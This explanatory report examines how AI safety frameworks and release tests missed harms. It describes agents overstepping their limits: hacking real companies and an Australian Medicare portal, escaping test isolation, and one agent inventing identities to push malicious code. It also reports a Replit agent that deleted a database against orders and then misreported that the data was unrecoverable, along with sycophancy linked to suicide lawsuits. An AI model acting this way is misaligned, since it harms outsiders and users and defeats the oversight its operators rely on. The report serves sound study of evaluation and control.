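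Anthropic's explanation changed within six weeks. In July it called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because it was arguably reasonable for the models to treat what they found as simulated. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both operational security and the models' behaviour. The September assessment identified two faults in that behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

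The later explanation is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model clearly concluded this only about 1% of the time. Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but not significantly less likely to proceed, and it abandoned its original plan only when the evidence was unambiguous.

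Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed, almost without question, that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But a more cautious model would have stopped despite the misconfiguration.

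### What propensity tests added

Anthropic had tested propensity before releasing Mythos 5. It trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task can't legitimately be done. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

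So the tests detected a difference but made it look unimportant. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. It has since built simulated versions of that situation and two others. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of five Anthropic models misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment during ordinary coding work | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
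|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of these models, yet it took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5, a difference that a capability score could not have shown. Propensity scores also varied by scenario. Sonnet 4.6 was among the better models in the hacking exercise but the worst in ordinary coding. If Anthropic had used only the Hugging Face scenario, it would have cleared Mythos 5 completely.

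A propensity test therefore has to recreate the right circumstances, which is much easier after an incident than before one. The percentages are also poor forecasts of how often models will misbehave in real use, because the automated tester in the hacking exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Every model that took a severely harmful action in that exercise had also correctly said that something about the situation was fake.

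### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in a hacking exercise where the agents' internet access was intentional rather than misconfigured. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise in July 2026, with seven models. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests, and AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

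In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it writes that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), and the tenth was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). Both models are very good at hacking, so this difference again suggests that skill and propensity are separate. The gap may be exaggerated, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

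Human decisions contributed here too. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering and had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This error can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

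Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report by AISI. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about why newer models did better. Newer models may be better trained, or they may be better at recognising a test, in which case their propensity scores understate how likely they are to misbehave. AISI had already described testing whether a model will misbehave as "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what it can do.

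Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Four developers have been affected, so one company's training methods cannot be the whole cause.

### The Medicare breach

The agents in the Anthropic and AISI incidents had been told to hack something, even if they hacked the wrong target. But on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

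The direct effects seem to have been small. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the authorities did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

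OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

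Cyber evaluations had shown that OpenAI's models could do this, but checking a hacking score is not an obvious step before asking an agent to research health spending. A propensity test based on hacking exercises could also easily have missed the problem. A better test would give the agent an ordinary research task with the missing data off limits and record whether it stops. Misconfiguration explains less here than at Anthropic. The portal had a security flaw and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, but nobody had told the agent that the website was simulated.

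Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The Medicare case, which involved another company's model, and the attempts to leave the test environment in Anthropic's own coding scenarios are reasons not to assume the same of agents in general.

More cases came to light in the autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of the four incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Nolan (2026) describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on how hard companies search and how much they publish, and the true number could be considerably higher.

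### A deleted database

An AI agent can cause damage without hacking anything. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not recover the data.

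Replit was selling the ability that caused the loss, because customers wanted an agent that could write software and manage a database by itself. Deleting a database takes no unusual skill, so a harder capability test would not have helped. Under this report's definitions, the loss was a miss. A useful propensity test would have checked whether the agent obeyed an instruction to stop when it had a problem to fix and was able to make changes.

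Much of the fault lay in the product's design, which let the agent alter live data while it was still developing the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, which protects customers even if the agent's behaviour doesn't improve.

### Did the frameworks foresee this?

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that developers did foresee harm without an attacker. The frameworks of all three large developers cover misaligned models in some form, and Anthropic's system cards had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness before the incidents.

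This reply is partly right. The Hugging Face breach fits the category of loss of control quite well, since the agents escaped their isolation, coordinated without permission and took over some of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" about loss of control. Someone who had taken loss of control seriously would have been less surprised than someone who worried only about criminals.

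Loss of control describes the other cases less well. Discussions of it often concern a model that pursues its own goals and evades oversight. Anthropic found neither in its four incidents, where the models were trying to finish their assigned exercises. The Medicare agent was looking for data on medical spending. A category broad enough to include all of these events would be hard to prove wrong, and it would not have helped a developer choose which test to run. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

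The frameworks also assumed that most of the danger would begin at release. OpenAI required safeguards during development only at its Critical threshold, so that requirement did not cover the models that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since required monitoring in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. The new requirement still depends on a model's level of capability, but it also protects outsiders from OpenAI's own tests.

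## Harms from abilities judged harmless or left untested

Developers had tested the hacking skills used in the 2026 break-ins, but other harms have come from abilities that sound harmless, such as agreeing with people, keeping a warm conversation going or editing a photograph.

After this kind of harm, critics often say that the company had judged the ability harmless, which can mean three things. Sometimes the behaviour was *tested and passed*, meaning the developer measured it before release and liked the result. The remedy is a better test. Sometimes the risk was *known but not a reason to block release*, meaning employees had noticed it, and perhaps written about it, but nothing they found would have stopped the launch. The remedy is a stricter release rule. Sometimes the harm was *not thought of*, which is hardest to remedy because nobody knows what to test. All three are misses because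 no evaluation used to decide on release showed signs of the harm, and one case can involve more than one of them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The model's responses had become sycophantic, meaning too geared towards pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), they flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

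The problem began in training. OpenAI has a model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

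OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch.

| Check | What it looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
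| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |

The A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one in real use, had the same weakness as the training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not it has improved. OpenAI says only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

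The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI put the favourable numbers ahead of the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The company listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns but reported no injuries from those few days, so the episode is better evidence about testing than about harm.

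OpenAI had tested the model's general behaviour, and the model passed. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, discourages it. But sycophancy was not a reason to block release, and no release test measured it. OpenAI's researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. Nobody seems to have considered that several changes, each harmless alone, could together cause harm.

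Dangerous-capability evaluations would not have helped. OpenAI ran them only on models that might be at the frontier, and a sycophantic model needs no unusual skill to hurt a user who has no bad intentions.

### What OpenAI had written in 2024

OpenAI had published a full assessment of GPT-4o eight months before the update. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated the model low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion. OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy any model rated medium or below.

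The card also discusses emotional reliance, but in a chapter on societal impacts, where OpenAI gave no ratings. Some early testers used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that these instances "appear benign" but called for more research into how the effects might develop over longer periods. It added that a model's ability to remember details about a person could encourage dependence, and that socialising with a chatbot might help lonely people but affect healthy relationships.

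OpenAI's forecast about emotional reliance was quite good. It identified attachment, memory and long use as possible sources of trouble. But the forecast did not affect the release, because there was no threshold for societal impacts. This is the clearest case here of a known risk that was not a reason to block release.

The 2024 card shows that OpenAI had already anticipated that users might become attached to the model. After the failed update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. The scale of that use may well have been new.

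The same card shows that OpenAI did act on one harm far short of a catastrophe. In testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it. OpenAI saw a risk of fraud through impersonation, so it limited the model to preset voices and added a classifier to block any others. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voices. Software can recognise a wrong voice in a short piece of audio. Emotional reliance is much harder to block because it may take months to develop and at first looks like customer satisfaction.

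### Deaths and delusions

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his loved ones and coached him towards suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. Character.AI, another chatbot company, had faced a similar suit the previous autumn. The judge in that case let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

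Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

Some of the cases involve more than suicide. In one, described in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT encouraged a man to kill his mother and then himself. A federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause a case over those deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes other plaintiffs' claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs.

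California began coordinating the state cases in February 2026, when there were twelve. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. On December 1, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 cases. A central question, whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, was still open. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families say that features meant to create emotional intimacy are design defects.

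State governments have also sued, Florida in June and eight others on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice, and poor tax advice.

One recent private suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*) that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. Mathias died a year after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, so if the family is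 right, the problem continued after both the withdrawal and the tests that OpenAI added during 2025.

Outside testers of GPT-4o examined self-harm, among other topics, and OpenAI checked how its models answered questions about suicide before release. In 2024, GPT-4o avoided unsafe text in 99% of the cases in OpenAI's standard safety tests, which cover forbidden content in general.

A 99% pass rate is less reassuring in a long conversation. Suppose someone in crisis receives 100 replies, each with an independent 1% chance of being unsafe. The chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Real replies are not independent, and test questions are not typical ones, so this figure is an illustration, not an estimate for GPT-4o. But it shows why testing answers separately can miss a danger that builds up over weeks. OpenAI later created a test that uses long, difficult conversations.

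Delusions come closer to a harm nobody had thought of. OpenAI's 2024 discussion of emotional reliance covers loneliness and relationships, but not psychosis or mania.

### What the share of users in crisis can show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentage of users who showed signs of crisis in a given week. The table lists these percentages and converts them into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, attributes that figure to OpenAI's chief executive.

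| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures don't count people whom ChatGPT harmed. One reason is that some of the people counted may not be in crisis. OpenAI's system has to tolerate false alarms to catch enough real cases, and when the condition is rare, even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms relative to real cases. Suppose that 500 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 400 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everybody else, that adds about 300 more. The total is about 700 per million, which matches the 0.07% that OpenAI reported, but more than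 two-fifths of those people would be false alarms.

Even a perfect count of users in distress would not measure the chatbot's effect on them. Many people are in distress before they open ChatGPT, and any product with 800 million users will have many such users. The conversation may help some of them. If it makes things worse for 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning and better for 2%, ChatGPT harms 12,000 people and helps 24,000. OpenAI would report the same 0.15% if the percentages were reversed and ChatGPT harmed 24,000 people and helped 12,000.

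The share could even rise while the harm fell, because a chatbot that became better at supporting people in crisis might attract more of them.

The lawsuits, by contrast, contain detailed conversations. The Raines allege that ChatGPT offered to help draft their son's suicide note, and a transcript containing such an offer would be good evidence that the safeguards failed. But the suits include only people who came to harm, so they can't show how often a chatbot changes the outcome, and a transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

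Comparing similar people who used different versions of a model would provide better evidence. OpenAI already gives different versions to different users in its A/B tests, and could check whether signs of crisis become more common in one group over the following months. However, deaths are too rare for a small test to measure, and it would be wrong for the company to give people a version it believed was dangerous.

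### Advice that is safe for the average user

A model can also pass a sensible test because the test includes no information about the person asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied advice on health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They based their questions on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might combine heavy debt, a chronic illness and little support from friends or family.

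Another AI model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with the user's profile. Without the profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With the profile, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For users of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice dropped to about 4, while the score for financial advice stayed roughly the same. For users with low vulnerability, the answers scored at least as high as they did for a generic user.

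Kempermann and colleagues found that adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not close the gap. They were testing whether real users might avoid the problem by explaining their situation. They tried both the facts that people said they would be most likely to mention and the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety.

The exact scores deserve little weight because they depend on one AI judge, whose ratings the researchers did not formally check against those of human experts. The direction of the result is more credible, since it held for all three models and both subjects. It also fits common sense, because advice to spend less on food is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

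This bears on the states' complaints about medical and tax advice. A developer could test such advice thoroughly, get good results, and still release a model that is unsafe for the people most likely to be hurt. The harm would come from an ability that had been tested and had passed, and testing with more questions of the same kind would not reveal it.

### Grok's image editing

Most of the harms so far fell on the person using the chatbot, but in January 2026, people used the image editing in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised pictures of other people. Women who say that Grok generated sexual deepfakes of them have brought a proposed class action in California. A federal judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

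It took very few steps to get from the ability to the harm. Making a bioweapon requires materials, a laboratory and months of work, and most people who tried would fail. Someone who wants a fake sexual image needs only a photograph and a tool that will edit it, and the image can harm the victim as soon as it exists. Almost every step works without expertise, so the only real obstacle is a refusal by the tool. For this kind of harm, testing safeguards is far more informative than testing skill.

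At least some AI developers had very likely considered this risk. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes removing graphic sexual material from the data for its image models, blocking erotic speech, and preventing the model from copying a real person's voice. The voice safeguard addresses nearly the same problem as deepfakes, since both involve a model reproducing someone's likeness without their consent. The Grok case therefore looks more like a known risk that did not block release than an unforeseen one. This judgement is about what AI developers in general knew, and the lawsuit may reveal what xAI itself tested and decided.

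### Were these harms the frameworks' job?

Defenders of safety frameworks can reply that the frameworks were designed for catastrophes, not for harms like these, so they haven't failed when a chatbot flatters someone. OpenAI described its framework in 2024 as protection against "catastrophic risks", and its current definition of severe harm requires thousands of victims or enormous economic damage.

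This is a sound defence of the framework's predictions. OpenAI never predicted that a model with low scores for hacking and biology would be good for its users' mental health. The framework missed the April update and the deaths described in the lawsuits, but neither contradicts any of its claims.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the decision to release. OpenAI also tested personality, behaviour and everyday safety to catch problems short of a catastrophe, but these tests had less influence. OpenAI wrote after the update that its review of general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of tracked risks. The framework was not presented as covering sycophancy, but it had helped to establish which kinds of evidence could stop a launch, and these did not include a few testers' sense that something was off.

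A harm that is very rare for each user can still affect thousands of people. If 2,000 of 800 million users were gravely injured, the rate would be one in 400,000. An A/B test with 100,000 participants would be expected to include only 0.25 cases, so it would probably find none. Nobody has shown that chatbots cause harm on this scale, but a developer can't rule it out just because each case involves only one person.

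These cases lacked a release test that could delay a launch. A company can create one without calling the risk catastrophic, so the cases don't show that sycophancy belongs in the same framework as bioweapons. The strictest measures in that framework, such as halting development or securing a model's weights, would do little for a lonely teenager.

### Is sycophancy a form of manipulation?

Another defence is that developers tracked the right category but tested for it badly. OpenAI was tracking persuasion in 2024. If sycophancy is a way of manipulating people, the April update's sycophancy belonged in that category, and OpenAI merely measured it badly.

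The state attorneys general make a related argument. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they treat some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They are accusing the company rather than the model, however, and no test of a model could detect the company's intent. OpenAI describes the sycophancy as an unintended side effect of training. The states may have a point about incentives, since a company that counts approval and usage as signs of success has less reason to notice that a model is too agreeable.

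Sycophancy and manipulation can both leave people with worse beliefs and keep them coming back to the model. But a sycophantic model leaves opinions where they are or strengthens them, and OpenAI's persuasion test measured how far GPT-4o could shift people's political opinions. A model that failed completely at changing minds could still confirm a frightened person's belief that strangers are watching the house.

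Kempermann and colleagues class manipulation as a dangerous capability and sycophancy as a propensity, which is the more useful way to divide them. Manipulation tests measure how much a model can change someone's beliefs when it tries, while sycophancy tests measure how often it gives in to someone when it shouldn't. A more accurate persuasion test would therefore probably have missed the problem with the April update as well. To catch it, OpenAI needed to test the model in conversations where the user is mistaken, angry or unwell, and count how often the model goes along.

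Google DeepMind's framework still has a critical level for manipulation, but that level also concerns severe harm. A model could be quite sycophantic and stay well below it. As the defence claims, the category was close, but neither the test nor the threshold suited the harm.

### The tests that OpenAI added

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. The second commitment matters more because it addresses why the April update was released, and a sycophancy score would not prevent a similar release if nobody had to act on it.

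In October, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for every future model. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the models' answers or advising on the approach.

The company tested the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on conversations it chose because models were likely to handle them badly. The table shows the share of answers that met the company's standards.

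| Subject | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental-health problems | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The August version did best on self-harm and suicide, the only one of these subjects that OpenAI's standard tests already covered. This is what one would expect if developers mostly fix the problems they test for, but the comparison is only suggestive because the three sets of conversations may differ in difficulty.

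The improvement is probably real, but smaller than it looks in the table. OpenAI used the same detailed guides to train the model and to define a good answer, so part of the gain may come from the model learning how it would be graded. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, depending on the subject, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable. OpenAI estimates that undesirable answers in actual use fell by 65% to 80%.

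All of these figures describe what the model writes. Clinicians have good reasons to think a calm answer is better for someone with delusions than one that agrees with the delusions, but a higher score doesn't show how many fewer people come to harm. Like hacking scores, these scores still need to be compared with later outcomes.

The new tests also remain outside OpenAI's three tracked categories and cover risks that OpenAI had already identified, some of them before the update. The most relevant change for unforeseen problems is an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try some models before launch and report what they notice. Volunteers may well notice an odd personality, but they are less likely to include a teenager in crisis, and a person whose delusions the model confirms may report that it works well.

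## Flagged abilities whose predicted harm has not been seen

Sycophantic chatbots caused problems that no release test had flagged. In other cases, a developer warns of a harm and takes precautions, but years later nobody can name an example of it. The warning may have been wrong, the precautions may have worked, or the harm may not have happened yet or may have gone unnoticed. Developers have issued such warnings about machine-written text, persuasion and biological weapons, and the evidence since then differs greatly among the three.

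### GPT-2 and the fear of mass-produced text

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, but declined to release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the misuses the company had in mind: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI had no safety framework yet, so it judged the risk from samples of the model's writing rather than against a threshold. The samples were reasonable about half the time on familiar topics and often poor on technical ones.

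OpenAI called the decision an experiment and did not expect to hold the technology back for long, since other researchers could build the same thing. It wanted to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the risks. It therefore released successively larger versions of the model, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A version with 117 million came out immediately, followed by one with 345 million in May, then one with 774 million, and finally the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

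By November, OpenAI and its partners had checked some of the fears. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full version. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had also seen some discussion of spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

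That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the public had only the smaller versions during those nine months. OpenAI had released these first because it thought they were less dangerous. The poor quality of the writing probably explains more of the lack of observed misuse, since a spammer who has to read several drafts to find a usable one saves little labour. OpenAI wrote that misuse would become more likely if such models became more reliable and coherent, and this forecast has held up well.

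### What machine-written text has done since

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. The study sampled 5.1 million pages and found that the share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

The mass production of text that OpenAI feared has arrived, but most of this text isn't necessarily false. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the group of sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, and on 11.6% in the group with the most. The least-linked sites include dog-walking services and roofing contractors, whose owners may have only asked a chatbot to tidy their prose. A count of pages also doesn't measure how many people read them.

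Some AI-generated content is plainly deceptive or careless. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had identified more than 3,000 "AI content farms" by March, and The Decoder reports that the number doubled within a year. Many of these sites exist to earn advertising money, so their owners profit whether or not anyone believes the articles.

The closest match to the 2019 warning is DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, it stopped copying other outlets' stories and began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site's articles from before and after this change. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busier period before AI. Its topics became more varied, and in a survey experiment the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones.

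DC Weekly also helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. AI was only partly responsible for this. Wack and colleagues describe the invented stories as carefully crafted, while the rewritten articles mostly served to make the site look like a real newspaper. They also cannot rule out that the operation changed in other ways when it adopted AI.

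A case from Anthropic's September 2026 report comes close to matching the prediction about impersonation. A China-based company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people, and it advertised the apps as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users.

Whether OpenAI was right therefore depends on whether its warning was about GPT-2 itself or about the ability to write convincing text. The predicted harm has not been seen from GPT-2, but it did appear more than four years later with much better models.

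The staged release probably didn't prevent the harm, because OpenAI published the full model in November 2019 and no known wave of abuse followed. It may have delayed some misuse, and it gave researchers time to work on detection. The web study estimates that there was very little AI text before 2022, but it can't rule out that GPT-2 produced a flood of text that nobody noticed. Visokay and colleagues assumed that AI text was rare in the early years and used pages from those years to estimate how often their detectors raise false alarms, so their correction for false alarms could hide a modest amount of GPT-2 text.

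### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

False text does little political damage unless it changes what people think or do. OpenAI's first safety framework included persuasion as a tracked category. Its Critical threshold, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their natural interest.

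OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. It said that its framework covers only what it defines as severe harms, and that many of the problems of AI persuasion need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would rely instead on banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigating influence operations. It didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion fails.

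OpenAI probably dropped persuasion from its preparedness framework, thezvi thinks, because of the rule that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He objects that persuasion could be irremediable in practice, because people who have been persuaded would see no reason to undo it. That would be a serious problem with a model near the old Critical threshold for persuasion, but nobody has shown that such a model exists. His other objection, which also applies to weaker models, is that a preparedness framework is supposed to track risks long before they become problems, and OpenAI did not even keep persuasion as a research category.

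Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected more reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said the decision "ignores context", since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving up on a risk just as their models approach it. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named found the change reasonable, saying persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack. Chatbots have also used the same ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

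OpenAI has a fair point about severity, because a manipulated election would usually cause mass deaths or huge economic losses only indirectly, if at all. But removing the category also ended its tests. Without scores from before each release, it is much harder to find out later whether the tests would have predicted any harm.

### Persuasive in experiments

Researchers outside the company have measured persuasion on a large scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, the study included more than 77,000 surveys in the UK on about 700 political issues, and each person had one short conversation with a model that tried to change their mind.

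The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes a study of real elections by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Similar experiments followed in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's views of the candidates, even among committed partisans, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

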